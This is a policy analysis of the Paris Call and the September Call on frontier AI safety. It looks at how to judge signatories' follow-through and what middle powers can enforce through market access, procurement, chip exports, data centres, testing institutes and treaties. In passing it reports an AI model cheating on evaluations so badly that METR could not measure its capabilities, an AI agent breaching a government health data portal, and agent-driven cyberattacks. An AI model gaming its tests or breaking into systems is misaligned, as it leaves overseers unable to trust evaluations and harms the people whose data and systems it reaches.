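Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the willing' for AI"), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. He will probably avoid any major move in Miami, where he takes over the presidency from Trump, and start private talks instead. One person familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing, the label for the countries that support Ukraine. Politico noted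 that those countries have spent nearly two years working on a security arrangement that does not yet exist.

Moving the subject to the G20 would also change which countries negotiate. The United States and China, which stayed out of the September Call, are both members. Norway and Finland, which started it, would have less influence over the compact than they would, because Norway is not a member and Finland is represented only through the EU. An agreement by Washington and Beijing to even one of the four guardrails would still advance the Call's aims.

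### How to tell follow-through from coincidence

Because so much is happening at once, a signatory can claim that almost any later event resulted from its declaration. Three checks help test such a claim.

Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for Bengio's organisation LawZero on 16 September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Both countries signed the September Call five days later, so the funding cannot be a result of it. A later date would not have proved a link either, since many unrelated events also follow a declaration.

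Officials who act on a declaration have good reason to cite it, since that makes their government look as if it keeps its promises. If they don't cite it, the link between the declaration and their action is probably weak. We can infer less from a citation, because officials can easily add one to a text they were already writing.

Governments usually say why they are acting. If they give a reason, such as an attack on their own systems, that would have been enough without the declaration, the declaration deserves little credit for the action.

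Britain and Norway's joint statement on AI of 12 November may have followed from the declarations. Ministers signed it three days after the Paris meeting, which both countries' leaders had joined. The two countries' AI bodies also plan to cooperate on testing, which both declarations call for.

The UK-Norway statement does badly on the other two tests. The Cabinet Office text names four existing arrangements between the two countries but neither declaration. The ministers give their countries' long partnership as the reason for the statement, which also covers defence, computing infrastructure and quantum technology. Officials could hardly have negotiated all that in three days. One phrase, about "UK and Norwegian initiatives" in international forums, may allude to the September Call and the G20 plan, but this is weak evidence, and the declarations probably did not prompt the statement. The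 ministers also wrote that the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Neither declaration includes such a sentence.

The Manchester Compact probably did not come from either the Paris Call or the September Call. Politico reported the G20 plan seven weeks before the Paris Call, so the plan cannot have begun there. The report came only a day after the September Call was launched, which makes that an unlikely origin too. The four guardrails cite neither text. Burnham cited briefings from the institute, conversations with the heads of AI labs, and the prospect of AI that improves itself with little human involvement as his reasons. He was also dealing with a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department. According to IBTimes UK, he told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not established who was responsible.

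The compact therefore isn't a result of either declaration, but it could become the way governments carry out some of their promises. If a British draft adopted the Paris signatories' evaluation framework by name, the first conclusion would have to change.

### What signatories have put behind their words

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has argued that the September Call needs diplomatic, political and financial backing. That is a fair standard, and the Call has received very different amounts of each.

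Leaders have made some diplomatic effort. Stubb and Støre personally recruited their colleagues, and Macron brought about 50 people together. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had met his foreign counterparts after Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, Karadeglija reported. But Carney had proposed the board before the September Call.

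Political capital is harder to measure. A leader uses it by accepting political damage, for instance by passing a law that a domestic AI company dislikes or by quarrelling with Washington. Leaders could sign either text without doing anything of this kind. The European Commission is using political capital by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is doing so under powers it already had.

Canada's figures give the clearest view of the money:

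| Recipient | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | $50 million | In the national AI strategy, before the September Call |
| LawZero | Up to $300 million, jointly with Germany | 16 September, before the September Call |
| Cohere, a Canadian AI developer | $1.6 billion | October, between the two declarations |

The first two figures come from CityNews and the third from Global News. The Cohere investment is 32 times the sum for the institute. That comparison is a little unfair, since building models costs far more than testing them, and a government may reasonably want a developer it can regulate at home. The two declarations contain no budget. Both safety sums predate the September Call, and neither funds the international institution that Carney asked UN members to explore.

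Australia, which also signed in September, has its own reason to regulate AI agents, because an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare data portal. Any new Australian rule on agents would therefore be hard to attribute even partly to the Call, unless officials cited the Call or copied something specific from it.

### Where each promise stands

In the table below, "not checked" means that the entry makes no claim either way about whether anyone has acted.

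| Promise | Who must act | What would show it | Early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework (Paris) | Governments, researchers, developers | A published framework that several signatories use | Not checked. Britain plans to publish proposed standards through a separate process | 10 Downing Street |
| Public repository (Paris) | Governments, researchers, developers | A public site with comparable results from several companies | Not checked | Promise: Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
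| Shared incident reporting (both) | Governments and developers | Common definitions, and alerts that reach other countries | Not checked | Promises: President of the Republic of Finland, Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Whistleblower channels (Paris) | Governments | A confidential contact point, and legal protection from retaliation | Not checked | Promise: Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
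| UN institution (September) | UN member states | A resolution or a negotiating group | Guterres welcomed the Call. Steps in the General Assembly not checked | Asianet Newsable |
| Trusted evaluation in all regions (September) | Governments and regional organisations | Countries without an institute getting models tested | Britain has offered its institute's expertise to other countries | 10 Downing Street |
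| New endorsements (both) | National leaders; for Paris, companies too | A dated official list | Paris: nine governments on the Dutch list, against six on Canada's. September: not checked | Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

The promised repository and whistleblower channels are the best items to watch, because outsiders can easily see whether they exist. Whether signatories have delivered the framework is more open to dispute, because they could relabel an existing document and claim it counts.

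New endorsements are the easiest result to produce and the weakest evidence of safety. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote after signing in September that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times. Another small state's signature would serve that aim, but Google signing the Paris Call would do more for safety.

### Moves outside the two groups

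Governments that signed neither declaration have been dealing with the same problems, sometimes in more detail. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Their commitments, which include using an external auditor, are close to what the governments behind the September declaration asked of companies.

The American approach is less open. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The big companies had read it in a preview that mostly left out open-source developers. That gives those companies a chance to prepare, while developers who haven't seen the rules may build models that fail the review. The Paris signatories' plan to publish findings in a standard format would avoid this problem,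 if they carry it out.

In October the United States lifted a block that had kept Britain's AI Security Institute from getting early access to models. This also affects countries that hope to use British expertise, because the institute can help them assess a new American model before release only if it gets the model in time. That depends partly on the US government.

On 20 September, the day before the September Call, American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. Their planned emergency channel for AI incidents therefore did not originate with the Call. The channel was still not working in mid-November.

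California has moved towards firmer measures. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes recommendations from a four-person expert panel, which Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. Under the proposals, state officials could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if its developer refused to contain it, and large developers would have to show that they can shut their models down. The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

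Both declarations left open who chooses the outside evaluator. The panel recommends that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they keep getting work. An auditor assigned by the state would have less to lose by giving a lab an unfavourable report.

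Newsom convened the panel after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies, and those attacks are enough to explain its work. The Paris Call could still affect what happens next. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in it to install shutdown mechanisms, so they would find it awkward to tell Californian legislators that having to demonstrate one is unreasonable. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

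## What middle powers can enforce without the United States and China

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, found that in 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its sample, American organisations 68 and the rest of the world 17. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Woodward and Rogoyski, reports that China and the United States also control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Neither government signed either declaration, so the signatories mostly want restraint from companies they cannot license or tax.

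Norwegian academics made this objection within a week of the September Call. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that Prime Minister Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, "Harsh criticism of Støre's AI appeal"). Støre accepts that the United States and China must be involved for international control to succeed. When the broadcaster NRK asked his digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he conceded that the question was fair and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

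The signatories have other tools too, though most would hurt the country that used them.

### Market access

A government can bar a company from selling a model until the company meets its conditions. Among the signatories, only the European Commission already has this power over frontier developers, under the EU's AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Of those 85 binding provisions, the EU had 26 and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none in force. The abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the paper later says South Korea does.

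Kenya, which signed the September Call, has drafted a bill that would require developers to carry out evaluations, assess risks and report incidents. If parliament passed it, Kenya would have stricter rules than most of the richer signatories. But a developer that disliked the rules could leave the Kenyan market at little cost, whereas leaving the EU market would be expensive.

A government that bars a model also loses the use of it. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5 so that they could find flaws in their own software. The American order of 12 June ended that access, and Washington lifted the order on 1 July (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*, 2026). If the Commission withdrew such a model for failing a safety rule, Europe's own defenders would lose access in the same way, perhaps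 for much longer.

A developer might respond to regulation by changing its paperwork but not its model. The EU's data protection law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and saw no point in keeping a second, weaker version. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full risk documents only to Europeans. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found the EU's influence on foreign companies less apparent for AI than for earlier digital services. However, Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

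The split matters less for testing than for safeguards. Once a company has tested a model to meet EU requirements, people in Kenya use the same tested model, even if their government never sees the results. But a company could switch on a safeguard such as a filter in Europe and leave it off elsewhere.

### Public procurement

Governments are also customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6 per cent of EU GDP, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Very little of that is spent on AI, but even 1 per cent would be €20 billion.

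Before signing a contract, a ministry could require the supplier to let evaluators the ministry chooses test the model. It could also write the shutdown and incident-reporting promises from the Paris Call into the contract, and could then sue if the supplier broke them. This would require no new legislation and would not depend on the supplier's own government supporting the declarations.

The buyer would face fewer bids, higher prices or a weaker model. A developer could refuse to bid, or could offer a special government version and leave its public version unchanged. The developer's home government could complain that the conditions discriminate against foreign suppliers, since the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and the EU's own rules limit such discrimination. Those rules have security exceptions, and a condition that applied equally to Mistral and OpenAI would be easier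 to defend than a preference for European firms.

Brookings recommends binding purchase commitments to build up industry in Europe, Japan and South Korea. Safety conditions might conflict with that aim, because a government that wants its own supplier to grow may be reluctant to reject it on safety grounds. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in June 2026, would add criteria other than price to public purchases of AI, but Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchasing decisions.

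### Chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether it may export them. The Netherlands signed both declarations, and its control over these exports appears to give it more leverage than any other signatory.

A Dutch ban on exporting ASML's chipmaking machines would affect an AI developer slowly, because ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, and Nvidia sells them to the companies that run data centres. Machines already installed would keep working for as long as someone serviced them. The ban would slow the growth of computing power for everyone over several years, including European users, and the Dutch government could not use it to target a single developer that had refused an evaluator.

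The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, a decision the United States encouraged. Withholding the machines from the United States would be very different, because ASML makes their light sources in San Diego and American export rules already cover some chip equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Washington could therefore stop ASML from building the machines.

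On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China retaliated within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers began to run short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended the order on 19 November.

Some writers think middle powers still have bargaining power. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that allies pool their positions in the supply chain and trade them for access to frontier models. Forethought, a research group, argues that middle powers should use the fact that the United States needs them to beat China. Both want a better deal for middle powers, which the United States could grant without making any model safer. Brookings advises against using supplies as pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers should avoid. That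 seems right when the demand is as modest as outside testing, since a threat to cut off the world's chip supply over evaluator access would not be believable.

### Data centres on their own territory

OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for large data centres in Abu Dhabi and near Narvik in northern Norway. Both host governments later signed the September Call. A host government controls planning permission, the electricity connection and the right to enter the building, and could make any of these conditional on incident reports or outside checks of how the operator contains its tests.

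In Norway this would build on an existing dispute over how the state allocates power to data centres. On the day of the Call, the Conservative member of parliament Bård Ludvig Thorheim wrote in Digi.no's *Norge bør ta initiativ til å stoppe ondsinnet KI* (2026) ("Norway should take the initiative to stop malicious AI") that this allocation should be more in line with the state's strategic interests. He was referring to the grid, emergency preparedness and Norway's own technology, but a government that rations electricity on those grounds could add safety as another.

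Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain models, and that regulators pay too little attention to this. A host country's conditions would cover both, but only inside the data centre it hosts. A company could move its riskiest tests to Texas and still serve Norwegian customers from Narvik. The host would also risk losing the investment. It would have most influence before construction, when the company badly wants the electricity but can still go elsewhere. The American government could also refuse to license the chips, and that threat is probably enough to deter the Gulf states, which depend on such licences.

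### Pooled testing institutes

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have an AI safety institute or a similar body, and none of these bodies has enforcement powers. Governments could share staff, computing power and test methods among the institutes without anyone's permission.

Middle powers could assess new models soon after release, as an example from July 2026 suggests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later the British and American institutes published an assessment of its hacking ability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot had not signed the Seoul commitments or anything else that obliged it to take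 part, but governments still learned a good deal about its model within days.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders normally cannot do without the developer's cooperation. Pooling would therefore work best for models whose weights anyone can download, and for closed models once they are on sale. It would give less warning before a release, when warning is most useful, because a developer can refuse early access. The US government also blocked Britain's early access for a time this year.

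Testing models is the cheapest of the five options and the least likely to provoke anyone. Testing alone does not force a company to do anything, but a procurement office or regulator needs someone's test results before it can reject a model.

### Building models of their own

Some researchers think middle powers should stop depending on foreign models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would pool computing power, energy, data and staff to train frontier models. Members could not be cut off from these models and would have a say in how developers trained and tested them. Newer techniques let data centres in different countries work on one training run, though nobody has demonstrated the most promising techniques at the scale of the largest models.

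In an interview with Reed, the Carnegie Endowment researcher Anton Leicht put the price at around $500 billion over four years. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The EU's July 2026 tender for large AI data centres offers at most €10 billion in public money, and Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States. A partnership would also add another competitor at the frontier, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that it would not favour safety by default.

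### What Washington could do in return

Brookings lists several likely American responses to even a carefully framed joint effort by middle powers: licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors, and pressure through security alliances. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Norway all border Russia and rely on NATO, so pressure through alliances could matter more to them than any tariff.

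A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on 14 August suggests a quieter form of American pressure. The draft said that joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an AI agency that Norway and Finland set up without the United States. Reuters could not establish whether officials ever sent the letter.

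### From declaration to treaty

The more ambitious hope is that a declaration attracts enough support to become a treaty that changes how even non-members behave, as has happened twice with weapons.

| Process | Starting declaration | Treaty text agreed | In force | Governments that joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (Ottawa process) | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | About 160, after recent withdrawals | United States, China, Russia, India |
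| Cluster munitions (Oslo process) | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 | About 110 | United States, China, Russia |
| Nuclear ban treaty | December 2014 | July 2017 | January 2021 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Paris Call on cyberspace | November 2018 | None | Never | About 80, as supporters | China, Russia |

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended an October 1996 conference by inviting governments back to sign a landmine ban by the end of 1997, although they had no text yet. Fourteen months later, 122 governments signed the ban in Ottawa. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. In February 2007, 46 governments in Oslo committed themselves to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2008, and 94 governments signed it in December 2008.

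Both declarations named a binding treaty as the goal and gave a date, but the September signatories did neither. They have at least met again. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on the Call in October, after which Støre and President Stubb announced that experts from interested states would discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's Romanian report *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. That is more than the 20 countries at the launch, though the leaders who joined the meeting did not necessarily endorse the text.

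The weapons treaties also changed how some countries that had not joined them behaved. The United States never joined the landmine convention but stopped making and exporting the mines for many years. This restraint weakened under pressure, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024.

The nuclear ban treaty has had much less effect on its main targets, the nuclear-armed states. Countries adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since. Of the September signatories, Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa belong to the treaty. The Netherlands cast the only vote against it, and only Singapore abstained.

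Macron's 2018 Paris Call is the closest precedent for his new declaration, since companies signed it alongside governments. It gained more than a thousand supporters, including the United States in 2021, but after eight years it is still only a declaration. The UN adopted a cybercrime convention in 2024, but that began with a Russian proposal and had little to do with Macron's text. A declaration can therefore keep gaining supporters without leading to a treaty if nobody sets out to write one.

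All these comparisons are weak because the September signatories mostly ask for restraint from other countries' companies. Governments that joined the landmine treaty could keep their promise by destroying their own stockpiles, whatever the United States and China did, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. But if Iceland and Moldova ratified a treaty on frontier testing, no frontier developer would have to test more than it does now.

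The difference also gives signatories of AI declarations one advantage. OpenAI and Google want to sell to customers in countries such as Norway, whereas armies did not need Norway's permission to use landmines elsewhere. An AI treaty could require its members to buy, and allow on their markets, only models that had passed agreed tests. Members would then be giving up access to other models, and the treaty would work more like the landmine ban.

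### The landmine withdrawals

Three of the September signatories recently reversed such a sacrifice by leaving the landmine convention, Estonia and Latvia on 27 December 2025 and Finland on 10 January 2026. Lithuania and Poland, which did not sign the Call, also left. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, and its foreign minister publicly regretted Finland's decision. The two countries that launched the September Call therefore disagree about whether to keep a ban that a dangerous neighbour has not joined.

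The convention lets a member leave after six months' notice unless it is at war, and the three governments followed that rule. Their withdrawal is no sign that they would ignore a promise about AI, and for now neither declaration calls for them to give up anything their armies need.

Finland's withdrawal from the landmine ban would be a warning for any treaty that barred members from using untested models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. If Russia's hackers had a powerful model and the only good defence was an American model that had not been through the agreed tests, Finland would face a similar choice and would probably leave that treaty too. A treaty could allow exceptions for defence, but these would exempt some of the most dangerous uses.

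### Støre's comparison with the nuclear agency

The great powers supported Støre's model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), from the start. The United States proposed it, the Soviet Union helped negotiate its statute, and 81 countries approved the text in October 1956. Thorheim similarly pointed out that the largest nuclear powers of the time supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. These precedents therefore give little support for going ahead without the United States and China.

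Stubb told Politico that an agency like the IAEA within the UN is "our personal preference", according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. He added that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN. Støre suggested that the G7 and G20 might be more focused.

The IAEA's inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They compare its records with what they can weigh and measure, use seals and cameras to monitor stored material, and take samples. Their checks are based on fixed amounts, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. After Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors, the agency drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that lets them visit more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

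Inspectors need a state's consent for all of this. The state has to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and then separately accept the Additional Protocol. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers it recognises only volunteer certain sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency has no power to punish a state beyond reporting it to the UN Security Council.

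If governments copied this arrangement for AI, the countries with the most capable models would face the lightest inspections, whereas the September signatories want those countries to face the strictest.

An AI agency would also have to verify several quite different things, depending on what states agreed to:

- **That a developer ran the tests it promised.** Inspectors would need its records, its staff and some way to tell whether it had left out bad results.
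- **That a model had crossed a capability threshold.** They would have to run the model themselves, without the filters that customers get. Even then the result could mislead them. METR reported in June that one of OpenAI's models cheated so much on its tests that METR could not reliably measure what it could do, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note.
- **That nobody was secretly training a larger model.** In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states would limit the amount of computing in a training run, track AI chips and check what people used them for.

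Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, because inspectors can count them and few companies can make the best ones. But counting chips reveals little about what a finished model can do, and somebody can copy that model onto a few portable drives. An analysis from the European Leadership Network lists the usual objections to governing AI like nuclear technology: states do not control AI, reliable verification tools do not exist, and AI is harder to contain. It concludes that nuclear experts should help to adapt their tools. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) rejects the comparison altogether.

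A smaller body could agree on common tests, run them on models already on sale and call governments together when the results are alarming. It would need much less consent than an agency with inspectors at every laboratory, and it would cover most of what the September Call asks for, except advance warning.

### The case for going ahead

Supporters can point out that a dangerous model would harm middle powers no matter who built it, and that these countries have few other ways to protect themselves. Middle powers can also do some useful things alone. Schwab and colleagues found that they have done more to build the capacity to evaluate models than to pass laws that use the results. A parliament could close that gap without waiting for a treaty, by passing a law that attaches consequences to its national institute's findings.

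American and Chinese policy may also change, perhaps suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that lasting global rules may become possible only after a crisis, when doing nothing does more political damage than cooperating. Governments will then use whatever is ready, as they did with existing voluntary guidelines after Chernobyl. Common tests and agreed definitions of a serious incident would be useful then, even if Washington ignores them today.

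The companies are also less hostile than the White House. Altman told the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions about AI alone, and Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Reporter.gr reported. The executives may say such things because they expect nothing to come of them, but it would be awkward for them to fight a modest testing rule in the EU or Canada after asking for global rules.

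### The case against

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht makes the best case that middle powers can enforce little without the United States and China. He expects EU rules to hold only until they become a real burden, when a developer will ask the American government for help and get it. He thinks the UN has no power over an issue when a major power objects. He also thinks that foreign regulation works best while few politicians are paying attention, as with Europe's data protection law, and that everyone is now paying attention to AI.

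Leicht argues that the attempt also does harm. It lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports, and it uses up influence that a middle power needs for its own interests. He wants governments to prepare for the misuse of AI and for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to American firms. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that middle powers can win the race to adopt frontier AI well. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It halted an arms race that had continued for four years after the First World War, and did so only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

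Leicht's argument is persuasive about treaties and chip embargoes but weaker on the EU. He calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice a very effective tool, and mainly doubts whether the EU could enforce it under pressure. His priorities also leave room for the less demanding options, since a government that wants to adopt AI well has its own reasons to test the models it buys.

### The facts that divide them

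Much of this disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet.

So far, the evidence on whether Washington would retaliate over safety rules comes from disputes about other subjects. In December 2025, soon after the European Commission fined X, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country. That was a much milder step than cutting off the supply of chips. If the Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, the American reaction will be much better evidence.

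Evaluators could test the versions of a model that customers get in Europe and elsewhere to find out whether European rules lead developers to change their models or only their documents. If the safeguards are identical, the rules are probably affecting customers everywhere.

A middle power's threat to bar one of the newest AI models is more credible if the country can manage without them, which gets easier as the gap between them and the models anyone can download shrinks. Kimi K3's results in July showed that the gap in hacking ability was still large enough to matter to a government worried about its own networks.

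Leicht's naval example and Chatham House's forecast both assume that a treaty has to wait until the great powers' interests shift. Leicht and Chatham House differ on what middle powers should do until then. Preparing common tests makes sense if the shift is likely within a few years and the tests can keep up with the models. If the shift is decades away, or comes only after a disaster whose damage no institution could repair, a middle power would do better to spend the money on its own defences.
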